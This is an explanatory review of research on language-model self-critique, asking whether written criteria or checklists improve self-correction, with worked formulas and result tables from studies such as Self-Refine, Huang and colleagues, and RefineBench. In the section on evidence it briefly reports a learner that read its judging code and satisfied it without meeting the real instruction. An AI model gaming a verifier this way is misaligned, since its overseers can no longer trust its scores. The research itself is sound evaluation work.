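# Do written criteria make language model self-critique work?

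## The hypothesis, its terms and the reasons for and against it

In self-critique, a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, assesses its own draft, usually to revise it. Developers use self-critique to improve replies before a user sees them and to make better training examples. It is cheap because it needs no human reviewer, but its results are mixed. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, made a chatbot less harmful by having it criticise its replies against a short list of written principles. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to review their answers to school mathematics and common-sense questions, and accuracy fell.

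The chatbot was given a written description of the faults to look for, while the models doing mathematics were told little more than to look for problems. So one natural explanation is that self-critique works when the prompt states what a good answer must satisfy, and fails when the model has to work that out for itself. If this is right, anyone who wants better self-critique should write better criteria. Otherwise, writing criteria for hard reasoning problems may be wasted effort, and the money should go into calculators, proof checkers and other outside sources of feedback.

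### The loop, and two kinds of standard

In self-critique, a model writes a draft, critiques it and then revises it based on the critique, with a separate prompt for each step. It can then repeat the process on the revision. In an example from Bai and colleagues, a user wants to break into a neighbour's wifi and the draft recommends an app. The critique prompt lists kinds of fault to look for, including dangerous and illegal content. The model criticises the draft for encouraging an invasion of privacy, then advises against the idea in its revision. In some versions, the model skips the written critique and is asked directly for a better answer. Researchers call the process intrinsic self-correction when the same model does all of it without help from tools, humans or an answer key.

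An explicit criterion is a requirement written in the prompt, so the critic can check the draft against it. An implicit standard also determines whether the answer is good, but nobody has written it down for the model. For example, a parent who asks for a bedtime story of under 300 words has stated a length limit, but would also reject a story that frightened the child, without having said so. Every assessment rests on some standard. Bai and colleagues make the same point about AI systems in general when they argue that developers cannot avoid choosing principles, even if these stay "hidden or implicit".

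Whether a standard is explicit therefore depends on the prompt, not the task. The hypothesis is testable only because an experimenter can write a requirement into one prompt and leave it out of another.

### What "stating the standard" can mean

Studies differ widely in how much information their "criteria" give the critic. Suppose a user asks for a dinner menu for six guests, one of whom is allergic to nuts, on a budget of 60 euros. The critic could receive any of the following, ordered roughly by how much each reveals.

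| What the critic receives | Example | What the critic must still do |
|---|---|---|
| A general principle | "Prefer the safer and more useful plan." | Work out what safety and usefulness require of this dinner, then find the faults and fix them |
| A list of aspects | Safety, cost, quantity, clarity | Turn each aspect into a requirement, then find the faults and fix them |
| A list of error types | Ignored condition, wrong sum, missing ingredient | Search the draft for mistakes of each type and fix them |
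| A checklist for this prompt | "Is every dish free of nuts?" "Do the prices come to 60 euros or less?" | Answer each question and fix what fails |
| The list of failed items | "The draft fails the question about nuts." | Find the dish at fault and replace it |
| The reference answer | A finished menu that meets every condition | Compare and copy |

This order is rough, since a long and careful principle may contain more guidance than a carelessly written checklist. The biggest difference is between a checklist and a list of failed items. A critic with a checklist still has to discover that the dessert contains almonds, but if it gets a list of failed items, someone else has already found the problem and the model only has to revise, which is called guided refinement. A model that does this well has shown that it can repair a known fault, which is not the ability the hypothesis is about.

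Checklists carry a subtler risk called leakage, in which a criterion reveals part of the answer or of the way to reach it. The questions in the dinner example only restate the request, but in mathematics a question such as "Does the solution halve the product, since the figure is a triangle?" gives away a step of the solution. A better revision may then be due entirely to the hint rather than to better criticism.

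The table excludes bare verdicts of "wrong" taken from an answer key. Such verdicts contain no criterion, and with them the critic no longer has to judge whether an answer is wrong, which is its hardest task. Gains that depend on them are therefore not evidence for or against written criteria.

### Knowing, detecting, repairing

A critic needs to know the standard, detect where the draft breaches it, and repair the breach. It can have some of these abilities and lack others. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 pieces of step-by-step reasoning by Google's PaLM 2 model, on tasks such as sorting words alphabetically and keeping track of shuffled objects. They then asked five models to name the first step that contained a mistake. In one sorting example, PaLM 2 drops the word "hypochlorite" from the list halfway through.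 Alphabetical order is a familiar standard, and human annotators without special training agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were. The best model, GPT-4, gave the right location, or correctly reported no mistake, in only 53% of cases.

Correcting errors went better than finding them. When Tyen and colleagues told PaLM 2 which step was wrong and let it continue from there, it corrected between 18% and 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the task. Restarting from a random step helped much less. These rates come from 2023 models and are out of date, but separating the two abilities is still a useful way to study the problem. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) divides the work further into verifying that an error exists, locating it and correcting it. Its method gained 20 to 40% over ordinary step-by-step reasoning with a perfect outside verifier,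 and still gained something without one.

A written criterion could help with any of these needs. It may supply information about what the user wants, direct the critic's attention to where a fault is, or reveal part of the repair. If a study reports only a higher final score, readers cannot tell which of these happened.

### The arithmetic of revision

A short formula connects the three needs with the final score. Let *a* be the share of drafts that are right at the start, and *f* the chance that the loop spoils a right answer. Let *d* be the chance that the critic detects a wrong answer, and *r* the chance that revision repairs it once the critic has detected it. Accuracy after revision is then

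*a′* = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*dr*

Revision changes a share *af* of all answers from right to wrong (the right-to-wrong rate) and a share (1 − *a*)*dr* from wrong to right (the wrong-to-right rate).

If a model gets 60% of its drafts right, detects 30% of its errors, repairs half of those and spoils 10% of its right answers, self-critique leaves its accuracy unchanged. It keeps 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54 and gains 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.06, for a total of 0.60. If a written criterion raises detection to 70% and cuts the spoiling of right answers to 2%, while the repair rate stays the same, the model keeps 0.60 × 0.98 = 0.588 and gains 0.40 × 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.14, so accuracy rises to 0.728. Of that 12.8-point improvement, 8 points come from better detection and 4.8 from spoiling fewer right answers.

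*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) derives the same weighted sum, but with a single term for the repair of wrong answers in place of *dr*. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) uses an equivalent version. The sum implies that revision raises accuracy only if *dr* divided by *f* exceeds *a* divided by 1 − *a*. At an initial accuracy of 0.60, the critic must be more than 1.5 times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. At 0.95, it must be more than 19 times as likely. The improved critic in the worked example has a ratio of 17.5, so it would slightly lower accuracy at that level.

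Two of Zhang's measurements show the effect clearly. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, initially got 17% of a set of school mathematics problems right. It then corrected 35% of its wrong answers and made 19% of its right ones wrong, for a gain of 25.5 points. The larger Llama-3.1-70B, answering yes-or-no reading questions, also corrected 35% of its wrong answers and made only 5% of its right ones wrong, but it lost 1.1 points because about 89% of its answers were right at the start. Comparing final scores across tasks can therefore make criticism of the same quality look successful on one task and unsuccessful on another.

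The formula also shows that, to be interesting, the hypothesis must claim that a written criterion raises *d* without raising *f*, so that the critic tells good drafts from bad ones more accurately instead of just objecting more often. Making a model more suspicious is an easy way to make it detect more errors, but it may then also change more right answers. Yang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B with three kinds of revision prompt and averaged the results over three benchmarks. When the prompt only repeated the question, the model kept 90.9% of its right answers and fixed 29.3% of its wrong ones. When the prompt pushed it to find errors, it fixed 48.7% of the wrong answers but kept only 67.8% of the right ones. At those rates, a model that starts at 60% accuracy would end at 66% with the first prompt and 60% with the second.

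False objections do seem to be the main reason right answers go wrong. *MatSciBench*, a 2025 benchmark of reasoning problems in materials science, reports that revision spoiled 342 correct answers and repaired 233 wrong ones across five models. In 69.6% of the spoiled cases, the model had found fault with a correct answer and then changed it.

The product *dr* assumes that a model repairs only the errors it has detected, but a model that solves a problem again may reach the right answer without detecting the error. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested three older models on 500 school mathematics problems. Claude 3 Haiku identified only 15 of its 148 wrong solutions as wrong, but repaired 43 when prompted to verify and correct its work. The two prompts differed, so detection may have been better under the second. If it was no better, re-solving alone fixed at least a fifth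 of the undetected errors. An experiment on criteria therefore needs a comparison group in which the model simply tries again.

### The case for the hypothesis

To judge whether an answer is good, a critic must recall which requirements apply, test the draft against each, decide how much each failure matters and combine the results into a verdict. A written list of criteria supplies the requirements in advance and lets the critic test them one by one. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, distinguishes holistic rubrics, which require a single overall judgement, from analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions separately, and from atomic rubrics, which reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no proposition, so that the critic judges whether the draft meets it but not how well.

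Specific written criteria may make judgement more consistent. Chen and colleagues report work in which human raters agreed with one another significantly more after researchers split graded scales into yes-or-no items and kept only those relevant to each query. The approach also works at scale. For HealthBench, a test of medical conversation, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 dialogues.

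A list also gives the critic a stopping point. Huang and colleagues used "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer" as one of their prompts, which implies that there are problems to find. A critic with a checklist can leave the draft alone if every item passes. In the formula, the small questions should raise *d* and the stopping point should lower *f*.

### The case against it

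A written criterion can be explicit and still be hard to check. To apply "every step of the argument is valid" to the twelfth step of a proof, the critic must do the reasoning that step requires, so checking the proof may be about as hard as solving the problem. If the model made its mistake by treating a false theorem as true, it will presumably do the same when it rereads the proof.

A prompt that asks whether an answer is correct already states a standard, and correctness is hardly an ambiguous standard for a sum. If self-critique still fails on arithmetic, an unclear standard can't be the reason. A defender of the hypothesis has to reply that "correct" is too coarse to count as a criterion and that the critic needs finer ones. This reply is reasonable, but it changes the claim. Criteria are now supposed to help by dividing the judgement into parts the model can handle, and stating them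 is only a means to that end. Chen and colleagues also combine explicitness with division into parts when they define a rubric as explicit, structured, decomposable and verifiable, so the success of a good rubric doesn't show which of these properties was responsible.

Using many small checks can also make a critic more likely to reject a right answer. Suppose a right answer faces a checklist of ten items, and the critic wrongly fails each item 1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. The critic would need an error rate of about 0.2% per item to keep that chance at 2%. Tyen and colleagues found that accuracy on reasoning with no mistakes dropped considerably when they replaced one verdict on the whole with a separate, reasoned verdict on each step. They suspected that the additional verdicts created more chances for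 a false alarm.

Decomposition also does not suit every requirement. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that, when completeness matters most, judges who see a detailed rubric and give one overall verdict do better than judges who go item by item, because checking single items makes it hard to notice what the whole answer lacks. They also cite a proof that any finite, fixed list of criteria fails to capture some true measure of quality. Judges can also misapply clear criteria. In one study they describe, model judges favoured outputs from their own family of models even under fully objective criteria, and passed failing answers at rates of up to 50%. This is a concern for self-critique, where the same model writes and judges the answer.

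It helps to cross the two distinctions.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Stated** | The sentence must contain five given words. | Every step of the proof must be valid. |
| **Unstated** | The editor wants British spelling, but the prompt does not mention it. | The eulogy must suit a family that the model knows almost nothing about. |

Writing the standard down moves a task from the lower row to the upper one, but the task moves from the right-hand column to the left only if the writer can replace the hard requirement with easier ones. For British spelling, one sentence in the prompt should fix nearly all the errors. The proof task already has its standard and is still difficult.

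The two cases that prompted the hypothesis are in diagonally opposite cells of this table. Models criticising harmful replies had stated principles to apply, and the faults were comparatively easy to recognise. For mathematical answers, they had no criteria beyond correctness, and the faults were hard to find. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to how accurately models can assess their responses on a given task. Models can tell that a reply is inappropriate, but may struggle to see an error in their own reasoning. The observation fits this explanation and the hypothesis about written criteria equally well.

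### The rival view

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) set out the rival view most fully in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a critical survey of the research up to May 2024. They argue that models can refine an answer when they receive reliable feedback, but usually cannot produce such feedback about their own work. They say success depends on whether checking is much easier than answering, or whether something outside the model, such as a program that runs the code, does the checking.

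The cases Kamoi and colleagues consider favourable are tasks whose answers are easy to check. A model asked to name some politicians born in New York can verify each name separately, which is easier than producing the list. A sentence that must include five specified words can be tested by looking for the words. In the Game of 24, where a player must reach 24 from four given integers with basic arithmetic, it is easy to see whether the result is correct. Kamoi and colleagues liken such cases to having a strong external tool or an answer key. But all three tasks also have explicit standards, so they could support the view that stated criteria make self-critique work. The two views differ on tasks with a clear standard that is laborious to apply, and on tasks with a simple standard that nobody has stated.

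Kamoi and colleagues also object to much of the evidence that self-correction works. Some studies used the true answers to decide when the model should stop revising. Others began from needlessly weak drafts. In work on harmful replies, the first prompt often did not ask the model to be harmless. Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which a model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own output, used poor instructions or faulty examples for the draft and proper ones for the revision. In such a design, the critique step adds information that the model should have had when it wrote the draft. After setting these studies aside, Kamoi and colleagues found no major work that showed successful intrinsic self-correction on general tasks.

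That verdict is now two and a half years old. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five more recent models without outside feedback and found that revision improved the pooled results on every benchmark they tried. Their finer analysis, however, tends to support the rival view. Across the sub-tasks of a difficult reasoning benchmark, the average gain from revision was generally larger for sub-tasks that were easier to verify (rank correlation 0.65). Two language models rated the verifiability, so this figure is at best a rough indication. It also does not show what happens when somebody adds a written criterion to a task.

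The survey leaves open the possibility that written criteria help. It notes that most studies of intrinsic self-correction used simple prompts to obtain feedback, and it lists human-written evaluation criteria as a possible improvement. The negative results it collected therefore come mostly from critics that had no detailed criteria to work with.

### What would count as evidence

A fair test compares critique prompts with and without the criteria while keeping the model, problems and drafts fixed. *RefineBench*, a 2025 benchmark, comes close because it covers both unaided refinement and refinement with checklist feedback, on tasks with and without verifiable answers. But when the feedback already lists the failed items, it tests whether the model can fix errors, not whether it can find them. The drafts should come from the best initial prompt the experimenter can write, and a control group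 should have the model attempt the problem again without a critique.

The scoring needs equal care. *The Calibration Floor*, a 2026 paper, shows that a second attempt can appear to correct the first when it scores higher only because the scoring program can read its answer and could not read the earlier one. When the experimenters changed the prompts so that fewer answers were cut off, the apparent effect of revision changed sign. Scoring with the same criteria that the model has read can also mislead. In *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?*, a 2026 study of learning in robotics, a learner could read the code that judged its success. On one task it solved all 20 layouts under the criteria it had read, but none under criteria faithful to the instruction. Likewise, a revision may satisfy every item on a checklist and be no better by the standard that the checklist was meant to express.

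With those precautions, the hypothesis gains support if written criteria help a model detect more of its errors without making it change more right answers to wrong ones. This must hold on both easy-to-check and hard-to-check tasks, with criteria that reveal none of the solution. The support is stronger if the effect remains when the first prompt already contained the same criteria, because the critique has then done more than give the model instructions it lacked at first.

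The hypothesis would be weaker if models that can recite the standard still miss breaches of it, if criteria help only after somebody names the failed items, or if models critique themselves equally well without criteria on tasks that are easy to check. Criteria might also help a lot on easily checked tasks but hardly at all on proofs and long calculations. In that case, written criteria would supply knowledge of what the user wants, but the model would need another source for the ability to find faults.

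## Comparisons between tasks with clear and unclear standards

The simplest way to look for an effect of clear standards is to run self-critique on several tasks and compare the gains. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) did this on seven tasks with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Each model critiqued and revised its own output for up to four rounds. The feedback prompts consisted mostly of worked examples and differed from task to task.

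### Large gains on writing, none on mathematics

| Task | What the feedback prompt asked for | GPT-4 before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue replies | Scores on ten named qualities | 25.4 → 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | Why the review is not yet "very positive" or "very negative" | 3.8 → 36.2 |
| Writing with 20 to 30 given words | Which words are missing, and whether the text makes sense | 15.0 → 45.0 |
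| Making code readable | One suggestion to improve readability | 27.4 → 56.2 |
| Inventing acronyms | Scores on five named qualities | 30.4 → 56.0 |
| Making code faster | Why the code is slow | 27.3 → 36.0 |
| School mathematics | The error, found by checking the solution block by block | 92.9 → 93.1 |

For dialogue, sentiment and acronyms, the percentages are the shares of comparisons in which a language model preferred that version, while for mathematics they are the share of problems solved. A gain of 49 points in dialogue therefore can't be compared directly with a gain of 0.2 points in mathematics. Mathematics still stands out because, although GPT-4 had little room to improve, GPT-3.5 had more and stayed at 64.1%.

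Madaan and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of detecting errors. On 94% of the mathematics problems, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good, even though the worked example in its prompt began with a statement that there was an error. When GPT-3.5 revised only the answers that an answer key showed were wrong, it gained 4.8 points. This corrected only about 13% of its errors, so it was not good at fixing them either.

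The table only partly supports the hypothesis. The results for dialogue, acronyms and mathematics fit it, since the first two prompts named the qualities of a good answer and the mathematics prompt named none. But the readability prompt only asked for one suggestion, and GPT-4 still doubled the share of variables with meaningful names. It presumably knew what readable code looks like without being told.

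One weakness of the dialogue result is that the judge chose the better reply by the same ten qualities the critic had used, so the score partly measures compliance with the list. Human judges, who also saw the list, preferred GPT-4's revisions in 54% of cases and its first replies in 16%. A second weakness is that the prompt for the first reply, which was meant to list the desired qualities, described an interesting response as one that "is not interesting". Kamoi and colleagues blame this kind of faulty first prompt for exaggerated gains.

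Madaan and colleagues also compared specific feedback, generic feedback and no feedback. ChatGPT sped up 27.5% of programs with specific feedback, 26.0% with generic feedback and 24.8% with none. In the same order, GPT-3.5 scored 56.4%, 54.0% and 48.0% on acronyms, and ChatGPT scored 43.2%, 31.2% and 0% on sentiment reversal. The margins of error are about 3.5 points for the code scores and 8 points for the acronym scores, so only the sentiment result clearly favours specific over generic feedback.

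Any gain from specific over generic feedback came from finding and diagnosing faults, not from stating a standard. Madaan and colleagues' example of generic feedback, "Improve the efficiency of the code", already names the standard. Their specific version, "Avoid repeated calculations in the for loop", adds the location of the fault and a way to fix it. They also examined 35 failed revisions of code and mathematics. The feedback put the error in the wrong place in 33% of them and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. The model misapplied good feedback in only 6%.

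### What the answer keys contributed

Other early studies reported that models could correct their reasoning, with gains of about 7 points on school mathematics and 15 on common-sense questions. Huang and colleagues noticed that those experiments used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. They repeated the procedure with and without those answers, and added HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts.

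| Model and test | First answer (%) | Revised with the key | Revised twice without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

In the formula from the previous section, the key sets *f* to zero and *d* to one, so the model never changes a right answer and never overlooks a wrong one. On multiple-choice questions, each verdict of "wrong" also removes an option. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, point out that a very simple program could solve such questions by never repeating an answer. The common-sense test has five options, so random guessing among the untried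 ones would repair half of all errors in two rounds, while GPT-3.5 repaired 57%.

Without using the answer key, Huang and colleagues tested three feedback prompts on two further models, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 91.5% to 88.0% after one round with a prompt stating that the answer might be right or wrong, but only to 91.0%, a loss of one question in 200, with a prompt to verify the answer and explain. Llama-2's accuracy fell from 62.0% to below 42% after two rounds with every prompt. None of the prompts included a criterion more specific than correctness, so these results do not show what effect a list of criteria would have had.

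The results across tasks in this study give little support to the hypothesis, which would suggest larger losses on common-sense questions, where several options can seem reasonable, than on mathematics. GPT-3.5 fit this pattern, losing 38 points on common sense in the first round and less than one point on mathematics. But GPT-4 lost 2.5 points on common sense and 4 on mathematics. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in the common-sense test seem relevant enough that a model asked to reconsider may switch to them.

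### A problem that is cheap to check

More recent models can correct some of their reasoning without a key, and the clearest case is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT problem asks for a way to set variables to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. A clause holds if at least one of its parts is true. Take three variables, *x*, *y* and *z*, and four clauses:

1. *x* or *y*
2. not-*x* or *z*
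3. not-*y* or not-*z*
4. *x* or *z*

Suppose a model proposes *x* false, *y* true and *z* false. Clause 1 holds because *y* is true, clause 2 because *x* is false and clause 3 because *z* is false. Clause 4 fails because neither *x* nor *z* is true. These four short checks show that the answer is wrong and which clause it violates.

Finding the right answer takes more work. Setting *z* to true repairs clause 4 but breaks clause 3, and setting *x* to true instead breaks clause 2. Only one of the eight possible assignments works (*x* true, *y* false, *z* true), and it differs from the proposal in every variable. Each further variable doubles the number of assignments. An example from Stav and colleagues has 19 variables and 524,288 assignments, but a critic can check any one of them by going through 40 clauses of at most four parts. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey,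 describes this advantage of checking over solving as the theoretical basis of self-refinement, and warns that models may be unable to use it.

Stav and colleagues gave 234 SAT problems to five models. They also used BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after revision. "Gemini Pro" is Gemini 3 Pro in the first three rows and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the last, because Google withdrew the newer preview during the study.

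| Test | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 34.6 → 65.0 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 60.7 → 82.9 | 97.0 → 100 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard, open answers | 17.0 → 25.7 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 80.9 → 82.3 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard, multiple choice | 27.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 84.0 → 85.1 |
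| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.5 → 12.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

Stav and colleagues report that revision removed about 66% of errors on SAT on average, ranging from 46% for Mistral Large to 100% for Gemini Pro. Revision changed at most 2.1% of answers from right to wrong on SAT, but up to 13.25% on the multiple-choice half of BIG-Bench Extra Hard. These are shares of all answers, so they understate the contrast. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the 13.25% rate, initially got only 35% of those questions right, so it changed 38% of its right answers to wrong ones. On SAT, it had 177 right answers and changed none of them to wrong ones.

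On Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, the small net gain looks more like the result of guessing again than of correcting errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 first answered 22 of 200 questions correctly. Revision made 17 of those answers wrong and corrected 22 others, for a total of 27. Because the model kept only five of its original 22 correct answers, the result suggests that it could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones.

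The effects were less consistent in three word games, where revision produced a statistically significant improvement in five of the 15 model-game pairs. In Wordle, where the player must find a hidden five-letter word, revision raised Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's average score from 0.088 to 0.275 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mistral Large's score fell from 0.018 to 0.003 even though it changed essentially none of its guesses, which gives some idea of how noisy the scores are.

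### Stated criteria or cheap checks?

SAT has fully explicit criteria and benefits most from revision, most likely because the models could easily check a finished assignment. The criteria themselves probably don't explain the improvement, since the first prompt already contained every clause and a reminder of what makes a clause hold, so the critique added no new standard.

Some of the gain may instead come from a written procedure for checking, because the critique prompt told the model to go through the clauses one by one and the first prompt did not. Stav and colleagues also ran no control group that tried again without a critique, so the models may simply have benefited from another attempt. The low right-to-wrong rate counts against this explanation. Mistral Large solved only 35% of the problems at first but kept 94% of those solutions in revision. It would probably have lost more of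 them if it had started afresh each time.

The prompts also make it hard to compare SAT with the other tests. Critics of answers to Humanity's Last Exam were asked only to look for logical flaws, calculation errors, factual inaccuracies and wrong assumptions, with no procedure for finding them. Stav and colleagues argue that such differences do not affect their main conclusions, because they compare revised answers with first answers on the same test. This is a fair defence of the finding that revision helped on SAT, but it does not establish that revision helped more there than on the other tests because of the nature of the task.

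The paper's analysis of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Extra Hard is more informative, since the prompts were more alike. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 rated how verifiable each task is and how much reasoning it needs. The average gain had a rank correlation of 0.65 with verifiability and 0.54 with reasoning. The two ratings were only weakly correlated with each other (0.19). Starting accuracy was almost unrelated to the gain (0.05), so it is unlikely to explain the pattern.

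Gains on individual tasks tracked verifiability less closely. The largest gain from revision, 16.2 points, was on zebra puzzles, where the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house. The judges gave these puzzles 97 out of 100 for reasoning but only 36 for verifiability. The task they rated easiest to verify, matching brackets, gained 3.1 points. When models were considered individually, the correlation between gains and verifiability was significant for three of the five.

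The hypothesis is about how explicit a task's standards are, but nobody rated the tasks on this. Some tasks at the bottom of the list do have vague standards. Scores fell by 4.3 points on recommending films and 3.4 on spotting sarcasm, and rose by only 0.3 on picking the funniest cartoon caption. But scores also fell by 2.5 points on questions about sport, which mostly have factual answers. A model can't check an answer against a fact it hasn't learned, however clear the question is.

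Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, come closer to separating the two explanations. They tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, always asking for a verdict of correct or incorrect, and estimated how much accuracy would rise if a model kept producing answers until the checker accepted one. This measures selection rather than revision, but both depend on the ability to judge an answer. The gains were larger for SAT, Sudoku and mathematics than for common sense and specialist knowledge. Matrix multiplication helps separate the explanations because its standard is as exact as that of SAT, but checking a product offers no comparable shortcut. It was in the group with smaller gains.

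When models checked their own answers, the gains were small on every task, and the strongest reasoning models gained least. Lu and colleagues suspect that these models already check their work while solving problems. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 models and 1 to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Such checking might also explain why Gemini Pro gained so little outside SAT. However, *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model to solve problems did not bring a matching improvement in its judgement of its own answers.

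A language model can be a poor critic even when a task has explicit rules and its answers are easy to check. In graph colouring, the solver colours the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour, and a critic only has to check each connection in turn. *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (2023) reports that GPT-4 accepted just two of 100 correct colourings. It typically claimed that two points of the same colour were connected when they were not. Stechly and colleagues found that GPT-4's self-critique made results worse on almost all the formal problems they tried, while a reliable external checker made them better. With that checker, telling GPT-4 only that its answer was wrong often worked as well as giving it a detailed explanation.

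Stechly and colleagues doubted that the theoretical ease of checking would help a language model if it mainly retrieves text similar to what it has seen. The SAT results suggest that Stechly and colleagues were too pessimistic about later models, but they were right that a short computer program can easily do a check that a particular model can't.

The word game Codenames is the opposite case, with a clear standard that no simple procedure can check. A player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to three target words and away from three decoys. Stav and colleagues told the critic to judge each clue on those two criteria, which required predicting what the partner would think of. Both Gemini models improved significantly, but Claude Haiku 4.5's average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. It replaced 98.7% of its clues even though it was allowed to accept good ones unchanged.

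## The same problems with the checklist withheld and supplied

*RefineBench*, which Young-Jun Lee, Seungone Kim and colleagues released in November 2025, is the most direct test of the hypothesis so far. Unlike the comparisons between tasks, it keeps the problems fixed and varies what the model knows about the marking. It has 1,000 problems in 11 domains, each with its own checklist. Thirty-four models answered the problems and had four chances to revise, without help in one run and with a list of the items they had failed in another. The smaller experiment that bears most closely on the hypothesis tested two of these models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which also revised with the complete checklist but without being told which items they had failed.

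### Problems, checklists and scoring

The problems come from humanities essay exams at South Korean universities, the California bar exam, a Stanford collection of mathematics and statistics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam. There are 321 problems in mathematics, 185 in humanities and social science, 163 in statistics, 142 in law, and 189 across the other seven domains. Some problems have a single correct answer, while others require an essay or a proof.

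The checklists average 9.9 yes-or-no items and have at most 23. Some institutions supplied their own marking criteria, but most problems came with only a reference answer. For those, Lee and colleagues had three language models write a checklist from the problem and the reference answer, then edited the result by hand. The instructions called for items that are "very detailed and specific", such as whether a response reaches a certain intermediate conclusion in the reference answer.

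To check the lists, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mark each reference answer against its checklist, and they dropped the 1.1% of items that the reference answers failed. Six experts with doctorates then reviewed 854 items from 100 problems and judged 96.1% of the items appropriate. These checks show that the items are relevant and that a good answer can satisfy them, but not whether a bad answer could too, or how much an item reveals to a model that reads it.

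GPT-4.1 also marked the models' answers, and an answer passed only if it met every item. Under this strict standard, only 29.5% of Gemini's first answers passed, although they met 72.5% of all items. The standard also makes the judge's errors matter more. GPT-4.1 agreed with human experts on 90% of a sample of items. If its errors were independent and equally common on good and bad answers, a flawless answer to a ten-item checklist would pass only 35% of the time. But Claude Opus 4.1 passed 81.7% of problems after one revision with its failed items listed, so GPT-4.1 can't have rejected good answers that often. It probably erred more often by missing faults.

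### Three levels of help

The prompt for revising without help let the model either continue or, if there was "absolutely nothing left to refine", reply with a stop word. The criteria prompt offered the same choice but printed the checklist first. It probably included the whole checklist, not just the items the model had failed, because Lee and colleagues refer to "complete checklists" and the prompt in their appendix has a slot for the checklist, not for feedback. However, they also describe this prompt in one sentence as indicating only the elements that need revision. The guided prompt listed only the failed items, reworded from questions into demands, and did not offer the option to stop.

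| Model and help | First answer | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no help | 29.5 | 30.7 | 31.1 | 31.1 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, full checklist | 29.5 | 70.7 | 72.8 | 74.6 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed items | 29.5 | 76.4 | 87.9 | 92.3 | 94.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no help | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, full checklist | 4.7 | 45.0 | 49.5 | 48.3 | 48.2 |
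| Llama 3.1 70B, failed items | 4.7 | 43.2 | 59.2 | 66.9 | 69.7 |

The numbers are percentages of problems passed. For both models, one look at the checklist did far more than four unaided revisions.

The other 32 models did no better without help. Of all 34, 20 finished lower than they began, and none gained more than 2.6 points. Nine of the 11 proprietary reasoning models, which are trained to think at length before they answer, improved slightly. The share of items met often fell even where the pass rate barely moved. Llama's dropped from 35.0% to 29.1% over the four revisions.

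When given a list of the checklist items they had failed, the strongest models scored close to perfect. Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 18.7% to 98.4%, and OpenAI's o3-mini from 19.5% to 98.2%. Small models gained much less, with Llama 3.1 8B ending at 30.1%. Lee and colleagues write that most models with downloadable weights and at least 70 billion parameters exceed 90% in this condition, but in their results only one of them does, DeepSeek-R1, at 91.4%. Success may also depend on the length of the work. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) finds that research agents are unreliable at revising long, cited reports after a user comments on them.

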